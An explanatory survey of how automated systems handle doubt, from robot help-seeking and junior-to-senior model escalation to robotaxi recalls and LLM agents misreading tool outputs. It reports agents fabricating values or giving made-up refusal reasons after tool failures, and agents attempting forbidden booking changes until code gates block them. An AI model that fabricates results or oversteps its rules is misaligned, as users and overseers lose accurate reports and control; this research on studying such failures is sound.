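In new scenarios drawn from the same distribution, the right option remains in the set at least 85% of the time. For a plan with several steps, the developer calibrates on the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step, so that the 85% target applies to the whole task.

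A robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen with an 85% target, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked for help in 67% of the kitchen tasks. GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, was biased towards certain option letters, but the method still reached the target in simulation by asking for help 86% of the time. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended the approach to teams, in which an uncertain robot can ask other robots for help as well as users.

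The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes every relevant object. If the vision software doesn't report that a bowl is metal, the model may rate only one option as sensible, and the robot will act without asking. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. If 1 scenario in 10,000 contains a hazard, the robot could fail in every hazardous scenario and still meet an 85% success target. A target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 calibration scenarios, because with fewer the method has to keep every option and the robot always asks.

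### A model that tracks its own chance of success

KnowNo checks for doubt before each step. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a small "junior" model instead estimates how likely its finished answer is to be right while it is still writing. If the estimate is too low, the junior stops and passes its partial work to a stronger "senior" model.

The estimate starts from the junior's usual success rate. After each token, or piece of text, the software measures a signal, such as how uncertain the junior was about that token, and updates the odds of success. If the junior succeeds 60% of the time, the odds start at 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in failed answers as in successful ones halves the odds, which lowers the chance of success to 43%. The developer has to use past answers to learn how common each signal is in successes and failures, because a model can have low uncertainty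 about every word and still be wrong.

Let b be the current chance of success, q the senior's chance of being right, L the loss from a wrong answer, γ the price of escalating, κ the price of each further token and T − t the number of tokens left. Escalating loses γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing the answer loses (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Escalation is therefore better when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

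In Shaikh's simulation, q was 0.9, L was 1, γ was 0.15, κ was 0.002 and answers had 40 tokens. The threshold falls from 82.8% after the first token to 75% after the last. But the formula compares escalating now only with finishing the answer, not with reading a few more tokens before deciding. Since the junior started at 60%, well below the threshold, it handed over 62% of the questions after one token.

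Working backwards from the last token gives a better schedule, as in other problems about when to stop gathering evidence. The threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the end, where it jumped to 75%. With this schedule, the system escalated 40% of questions and got 96.0% right, at a lower average price than the simple formula, which got 93.4% right. The senior alone got 90.1% right. The combination beat it partly because the simulated senior was equally reliable on every question. A real one would do worse on hard questions, which it is more likely to receive.

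Shaikh also proved that, with the simple threshold, bad estimates add a loss of at most L times the average gap between the junior's estimate and the best estimate that the same signals allow. If that gap is 10 percentage points, wrong decisions about escalating add at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong answer. This limit is of little use if the signals are uninformative, because then even the best estimate cannot distinguish failures from successes. To test overconfidence, Shaikh gave some failing answers the signals of successful ones. As the share of such failures rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the junior's escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

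The test with real models used a small and a large version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming tasks. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%. The small model handed a task over when its estimate fell below a constant threshold, so the experiment did not test the more elaborate schedule. The small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. A system that let it finish before deciding whether to hand over generated about 43% more tokens for similar accuracy. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model needs more computation per token.

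The senior also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks the junior failed, so even perfect escalation could have solved only 83.3% of tasks. A model similar to the one it checks tends to find the same cases hard, which makes it a weaker safety check than its average score suggests. At the start of an answer, the junior's estimates separated successes from failures little better than chance, so an agent that takes a dangerous action early may do so before it has any useful warning.

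### The person who receives the question

A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres while a remote operator spends ten seconds understanding the scene, but it needs only 40 metres to stop if it brakes hard. If the hazard is closer than 200 metres, the car must slow down or stop before the answer arrives, and in traffic that can cause the rear-end collision that asking was supposed to avoid. Escalation therefore suits a stopped robotaxi much better than one moving at speed. A coding agent can usually wait, but its developer still has to choose what it does meanwhile. If it carries on by default and the answer comes too late, the result is the same as if the agent had never noticed the problem.

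People also respond more slowly after many false alarms, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* measured this by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. On the general ward, only 1.0% of alarms about a patient's condition needed action. The researchers counted how many of each patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action, and modelled how long a nurse outside the room then took to check a potentially critical alarm.

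| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that sends dozens of pointless questions can't count on a fast reply to the next one.

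Reviewers may also miss hazards because hazards are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images they read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

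Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people searching for rare targets mostly remain able to tell them from other things, but require more evidence before reporting one. Several of the experiments they review, including one on spotting road hazards, found this shift only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. This suggests how approval can become a habit, since someone who approves an agent's requests all day and sees nothing go wrong gets steady feedback that approving was correct. However, the experiments involved searching images, not approving an agent's requests.

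*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce and notes that it also occurs in airport security officers. Some laboratory studies reduced it with short periods when targets were common and participants received feedback. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases into routine work to measure how many reviewers miss. A developer could do the same in an approval queue with fake hazards that trigger no real action, though checking them would take some of the reviewer's time.

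### Rules the agent cannot waive

All the methods so far rely on the agent to recognise doubt. A fixed gate is ordinary code that checks a proposed action against a rule and blocks it if it breaks that rule, however confident the agent is. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on simulated airline customer service. The agent's written instructions specified which bookings it could cancel or change, but the booking tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even a forbidden one.

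The agent used GPT-4o mini and attempted 50 tasks five times each. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so neither the agent nor its operator had an obvious sign of trouble. The team then added four gates. Before each change, a gate checked the request and the database, then either allowed the request or rejected it with a reason. One gate blocked cancellations that the fare rules forbade, and another blocked changes to the number of passengers.

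With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 attempts found nearly the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded all five times rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the user lied to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Because the gate checked the booking record rather than relying on the user's story, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts across several configurations, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. A newer model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes. The gates raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6% over 250 attempts, but the team did not repeat that test.

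The gates varied in quality. The cancellation gate correctly blocked 161 requests in the audit, with no wrong blocks, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The gate on baggage changes blocked 42 requests, 40 of which were legitimate. Some agents also failed after a correct block, in one task by retrying repeatedly instead of finding a permitted solution. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, success was slightly lower with gates, mostly because one of them had a bug. The team wrote the gates for the same tasks it tested them on, so they might help less on other tasks.

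A gate works only if code can check from the available data whether an action breaks a rule. For example, it could stop a coding agent from installing a file whose checksum does not match the published one, even if the agent had dismissed the warning about the skipped certificate check. But code could not determine what a user meant by "the old stuff", and nobody can write a gate for a hazard they have not thought of. The developer also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the request through in that case, which avoids blocking legitimate work but removes the protection.

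### Three designs on the same events

Whether an agent should react, abstain or escalate depends on numbers that a developer can estimate. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 unusual events, including 20 hazards, and sorts the events into three groups.

| Agent's estimate | Events | Hazards | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely enough to act on (25%) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Doubtful (5%) | 200 | 10 | 190 |
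| Very unlikely (0.05%) | 9,780 | 5 | 9,775 |

All three designs react to the first group and ignore the last, differing only in how they treat the 200 doubtful events. An agent trained with an asymmetric loss, in which a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, has a threshold of 4.8%, so it reacts to all of them. In total, it catches 75% of the hazards and reacts to 2.1% of the harmless events. An agent that abstains leaves the doubtful steps undone. An agent that escalates sends them to a person who has time for exactly 200 reviews. This person is assumed to perform like the radiologists in the clinic, who missed 30% of cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases.

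| Design | Misses | False alarms | Steps left undone | Reviews by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric loss alone | 5 | 205 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 5 | 15 | 200 | 0 |
| Escalation | 8 | 53 | 0 | 200 |

Escalation avoids 152 of the false alarms but adds three misses, because the person approves three hazards that the first agent would have stopped. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, a miss as 20, a step left undone as 0.5 and a review as 0.2, the total losses are 305 for asymmetric loss alone, 215 for abstention and 253 for escalation. If a step left undone is as bad as a false alarm, the total for abstention rises to 315, the highest of the three. This is roughly the case for a moving car, which usually has to brake to abstain.

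When a miss is more than about 51 times as bad as a false alarm, reacting to every doubtful event is better than asking this person, even if reviews take no time or money. At the radiologists' laboratory error rates (12% misses and 27% false alarms), that threshold rises to about 116 times. Asking a person is therefore most useful for moderately serious hazards, unless the person is much more reliable than the radiologists were.

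Sending more events to the same person can make the result worse. Suppose a more cautious agent also escalates the next 300 events, which contain 3 hazards. If the person reviews 200 of the 500 in order of arrival and the rest go ahead, expected misses rise from 8 to about 11, because the person never reviews many of the more dangerous events. Reviewing the highest-rated events first would prevent this, if the agent can hold events long enough to compare them.

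Any of these designs can include a fixed gate. If two of the five hazards that the agent rated very unlikely are files with mismatched checksums, a gate that blocks such files stops both without using any of the person's time, but the other three still get through in every design.

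## Objects and closures on the road

US law requires carmakers and robotaxi companies to report safety defects to NHTSA, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents. The two agencies' documents include cases of driving systems ignoring hazards at every stage from perception to braking. But companies write the recall filings themselves, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, mostly leaves the field for the cause empty, so readers often have to infer which stage failed from the description of the defect.

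### A pedestrian without a history

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

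| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (an unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

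Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's way. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, the goal was to travel along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, and because a single position gives no speed or direction, it treated the newly labelled object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software treated her as moving along the lane with the traffic, although she was walking across it.

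A person walking at a typical 1.4 metres per second covers about 3.6 metres in 2.6 seconds, roughly the width of a lane. A prediction that she would stay where she was could therefore be wrong by a whole lane by the time the car arrived.

The right label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could use their speed to predict their movement only as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as possible obstacles only if they were already in the car's path, so the car ignored unknown objects approaching from the side by design.

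The changing labels were a sign that the software had not reliably identified the object. A more cautious system could have slowed down for that reason alone, while retaining the fact that all the sensors had detected something. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that its predictions took the object's earlier positions into account.

### One second without braking

The car also had a rule that delayed hard braking. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back its planned braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car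 brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

If the danger remained after the second had passed, the car braked as hard as it could only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Under these rules, the delay could rarely help. An emergency was by definition a case where braking within the limits was not enough to avoid a collision. After another second at full speed, such braking would usually be even less adequate, so it could work only if the danger had eased in the meantime, perhaps because a pedestrian had stepped back.

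At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction of the woman's path at any time in the 3.5 seconds between the radar detection and that point would have let the car stop within the limits. By 1.5 seconds before impact it was too late to do so, but braking as hard as the limits allowed from then on would have cut the collision speed to about 30 mph. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

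Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The pedestrian's impairment and choice of crossing place also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

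The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these were off while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB concluded that switching them off without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. Uber later made them available during automated driving and allowed its own software to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

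### Estimating what a collision would do

If a self-driving car's software predicts less harm from hitting an object than from steering around it, the car will hit the object even when the software has detected it with certainty. The software in the Waymo car that hit a utility pole in Phoenix on 21 May 2024 had assigned the pole a low damage score.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists four conditions that had to coincide for the crash to happen: the pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; it had a low damage score; it lay in the car's intended path, as it might when the car was pulling over; and nothing near it would have made the car keep away. Another object beside the pole, such as a rubbish bin, might therefore have prevented the crash. This suggests how such an error could go unnoticed while cars passed many poles safely.

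The company recalled 672 vehicles, updated the software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and updated the map to include a hard road edge in front of them. The mapped edge can help the car avoid a pole even if the damage score is wrong again, but it can't help with a similar object placed there after the map was last updated.

Chains and gates caused more collisions than poles did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none causing injury. Waymo attributed them to the way the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", so the filing does not separate failures to detect a barrier from decisions to drive on after detecting it. The software that Waymo later treated as the remedy began to reach its cars on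 7 November 2024 and had reached the whole fleet by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during that rollout, on 11 December. Waymo wrote that the update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

### Slowing for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through but, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, "proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down was too weak a response to the hazard it had detected.

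Whether slowing down is a sensible compromise between stopping and carrying on depends on what it achieves. Suppose that driving into deep water loses 1,000 units at full speed and 900 at low speed, because a slow car may still lose control or stall. Slowing down itself loses 2 units, and stopping on a fast road loses 50. Slowing down is the best choice only if the chance of deep water is between 2% and about 5%. At 30%, slowing down and driving in loses 272 units on average, against 50 for stopping. Slowing down also gives the car time to look again, but this helps only if the car will still stop when the second look confirms the danger.

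Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

Under the restriction, people who watch the weather and edit the maps make the decision instead of the car. This should reduce how often cars encounter floods, but it would also prevent some trips on roads that turn out to be dry. A car that encounters an unforecast flood, or one caused by a burst pipe, would still have the old fault until Waymo changes the driving software.

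### Ranking one hazard above another

A driving system usually faces several possible hazards at once, and avoiding one may mean accepting another, so it can recognise them all and still choose badly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such an error. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again before the bus had finished. Waymo had designed the system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software sometimes wrongly flagged that a waiting car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved, ignoring children who might be crossing.

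The planner's rule for making way was harmless until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions led the cars to classify themselves as blocking a bus when they had not done so before, which made the rule dangerous.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and of no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and updated them in November 2025 so that they no longer prioritised making way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations NHTSA was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

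Freeway construction zones produced a similar problem. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. A passenger told CBS News that his car had sped through a construction zone with police chasing it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

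The Phoenix cases look like recognition failures. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to software that failed to recognise the zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It does not say how many of the seven cars made each error.

A planner could easily rank a closure too low. Braking or stopping on a freeway is dangerous, and a queue of merging traffic contains many vehicles the car might hit, while the lane behind the cones may be empty. If the planner mainly compares the chances of hitting the objects it can see, it will rate the closed lane as safest. A human driver understands the cones as a warning of hazards not yet in view, such as workers, parked machinery or a missing road surface, and the planner has to account for these as well.

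Better recognition helps with only part of this. Let d be the chance that a car recognises a closure and r the chance that, having recognised it, the car wrongly puts another hazard first. Then

chance of entering = (1 − d) + d × r

Suppose the car recognizes 90% of the closures it meets (d) and enters 20% of those it recognizes (r). It then enters 28% of all closures. Perfect recognition would reduce this only to 20%, so a company that worked only on detecting cones would not prevent most of these entries. Perfect ranking would reduce the rate to 10%.

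Waymo's June remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The software also responded better to emergency vehicles near construction. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

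### After the June fix

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from driverless operation and testing on all California freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The order took effect on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

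The patrol vehicles were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody passes and the road ahead clears. The car had to infer what the police were doing from how they moved, since the scene contained no unfamiliar objects. When Hogan first encountered a traffic break, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A driving system could adopt the same rule, since following a police car for a few minutes does very little harm even when it's unnecessary.

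Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one of which concerns closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, links to the filing and reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates these three incidents to 9 November. The state's account puts three cars on Route 101 on 5 November, so either there were two groups of three or one of the dates is wrong. If the dates are right, cars kept entering closed lanes after the second fix.

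Press reports also differ on the size of the recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites an early report of 3,871, but that is the figure from the filing for the earlier construction-zone recall, so 4,488 is more likely to be right. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

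The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. An instruction to stop still applies when the view of the person who gave it is blocked. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, its error was related to the one in Tempe, where the software discarded earlier information about the pedestrian. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

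After the June recall, Koopman had criticised this way of handling faults in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He argued that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, and then had further incidents with each. He thinks operational restrictions are hard to get right because the company has to know about every hazard in advance. The November incidents support him on construction zones, since a map can show planned closures but not unplanned ones. His complaint that Waymo tends to issue recalls only after high-profile news stories is weaker evidence, as he acknowledges that correlation does not show the cause. Recall filings are also a poor guide to when a company acted, since Waymo had already updated every affected car when it filed the recalls for the pole, the gates and the school buses.

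### Waymo's wider safety record

Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It went beyond the California order and suspended freeway trips nationwide, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets. The company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

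The company says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim can be true despite the recalls, because the average mostly reflects ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them in a closed lane. A fleet with 95% fewer would have five. If two of those five were in closed lanes, the fleet would be twice as dangerous as human drivers there, but far safer overall.

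It would also be wrong to infer from eleven reported entries into closed lanes in six weeks, with no collisions, that the cars are dangerous in general. The rate of such errors is unclear because the number of closures the cars handled correctly is missing. Regulators were concerned more narrowly that the same error kept happening near people working on foot. A crash record with no injured workers is reassuring only if the cars have passed enough workers for injuries to have been likely.

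Besides injury-free recalls, Waymo's record includes a January 2026 crash in which one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash.

### Braking for nothing

Drivers of ordinary cars call the opposite error phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners reported that, with driver assistance on, their cars braked suddenly and without warning, sometimes repeatedly on one trip. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at that point. By May, when it requested records from Tesla, complaints had risen to 758.

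The first figure amounts to one complaint for every 1,175 cars. This rate is a poor measure of how often the cars braked for nothing, because most drivers who experience this never report it to a regulator, while news of an investigation encourages others to do so. Drivers who complain may also not have seen what the car reacted to.

Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars in the autumn of 2021 over false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. An update to the test version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, had caused a communication fault between two computer chips, which led the software to misjudge the speeds of other vehicles. Raising the threshold for braking would have left this fault in place and made the cars slower to brake for real hazards. In Tempe, the software had no reliable speed for the pedestrian, and the car did not brake. Errors in estimating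 speed can therefore cause either a missed hazard or a false alarm.

Robotaxis have had the problem too. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 cars in August 2024 because they could brake unexpectedly. NHTSA had begun investigating in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching fast from behind, who then hit it. Braking then is worse than ignoring the approaching road user, because it leaves them less time to react. Zoox's cars also contributed to rear-end collisions by braking needlessly hard.

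These cases show that false braking causes rear-end crashes, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require counting all needless stops, including the great majority that nobody reports. Responsibility is also hard to divide, because a driver who follows at a safe distance should be able to stop whatever the car in front does.

A false alarm is much less dangerous if the car corrects it quickly than if it brakes to a complete stop. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the first car brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops, the second hits it while moving about 45 km/h faster. If the first car brakes just as hard but corrects the error after one second and then holds its speed, the gap never falls below about 8 metres.

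This suggests that a car could brake gently while it checks whether a hazard is real, instead of waiting a second before braking, as Uber's test car was programmed to do. The table compares three ways to use that second, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. After that second, the car brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops if the hazard is real, and holds its speed if it is not.

| During the one-second check | Distance needed to stop for a real hazard | Smallest gap to the car behind after a false alarm |
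|---|---|---|
| No braking | 49 metres | 20 metres |
| Gentle braking (3 m/s²) | 39 metres | 16 metres |
| Hard braking (7 m/s²) | 29 metres | 8 metres |

Gentle braking recovers about half of the distance that waiting would lose, and it shortens the gap behind by only 4 metres. The difference between gentle and hard braking matters more when the driver behind is close or inattentive. With a gap of 10 metres and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, one second of unnecessary hard braking leads to a collision, while one second of gentle braking leaves about 3 metres to spare.

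## Odd tool outputs: errors accepted and clues passed over

A language-model agent can usually check a strange result before relying on it by repeating the query or opening another file, but it often does neither. The result may contain a harmless quirk, a fault that makes it wrong, or information that should change the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up June's sales and write a short report.

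| The agent's step | What comes back | What it is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to the sales database | "Warning: language setting missing, using default" | A quirk | Carry on |
| Requests June's sales | "Status: ok", then exactly 500 rows, the last dated 14 June | A fault, because the rows probably stop at a limit | Find out how many rows there should be and fetch the rest |
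| Lists the reports folder | Forty file names, including "June sales, final, approved" | News, because someone may already have done the work | Open the file, or ask the user |

Only the harmless message contains the word "warning". The query returns a success status even though its result is cut off, and the finished report appears only as one name in a long list. An agent that looked only for error messages would stop at the harmless message and miss the other two outputs. Ignoring the cut-off result puts a wrong total in the report. Ignoring the finished file usually only wastes time, unless the agent overwrites it.

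### Failures with and without an error message

Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents rely heavily on error messages. The study tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking and share trading. In each faulty run, the software around the tools introduced one fault, either an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool, or a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20–60%. A separate model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value.

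Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials, though some of these reports were about real errors that the simulated environments produce. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 results contained a wrong value, agents would flag 59 of the wrong results and about 2,650 of the correct ones, so only about 2% of the flags would be on wrong results.

The contrast was sharper in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool result unusable. They called a response dishonest if it gave a value that the result could not support or declined with a made-up reason, such as a privacy policy. The share of dishonest responses was 10.2% with a neutral prompt, 14.1% with a short prompt like those that companies write for their agents,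 and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, although the team used a slightly different procedure to measure the last figure.

With the company-style prompt, no responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. That figure includes responses that repeated the placeholder as the answer. A person would notice that a balance of "[REDACTED]" is useless, so repeating the placeholder does less harm than inventing a balance, unless the answer goes straight into another program.

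### Partial data

A partial result can be more dangerous than an obviously missing one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and caused faults in 2,100 runs. They compared each final answer with the right one and counted a fabrication when an agent confidently stated a wrong or unsupported value. The share of runs that ended in fabrication ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one run, the agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

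The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where the tool returned partial data and 15.3% of runs where it denied permission. In 78.1% of the runs with a denial, the agent admitted that it had no answer. The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because in nearly a third of those runs the fault never occurred or left the data intact. To check that the content was responsible, the team kept the fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of these runs with partial data and 16.0% with a denial.

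Kaynar and colleagues found that when a tool call visibly failed, agents that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three or more times. Repeating the call rarely produced a right answer, however, and the pattern may arise partly because flat denials prompt both more retries and more admissions of failure. When the faulty data looked valid, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. The researchers call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data as soon as it receives it and bases its answer on it.

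Sethi and colleagues found that only 3.5% of responses to cut-off results were dishonest under the company-style prompt. Their results stopped before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. But an agent that adds up half a list of sales still gets a total, and nothing about that total shows that the other half is missing.

### Wrong values that replace right ones

An agent may know the right answer and still give it up when a tool contradicts it. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), using 14 models and three tools: web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. For the search test, they had a model rewrite real search results to support a plausible wrong answer, for example by naming a former German chancellor as the current one. They then measured how often the agent repeated the corrupted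 content in its final answer.

| Tool | Adopted the corrupted content | Adopted it despite answering correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Believing a search result is often sensible because a model's memory may be out of date. Another search could not have found the right answer either, since the rewriting removed it from the results. The second column is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust. On questions whose answers never change, models gave up a correct answer 53.9% of the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. Another set of altered results named "11" as the German chancellor, and agents adopted entirely unrelated answers like this in 12.6% of cases.

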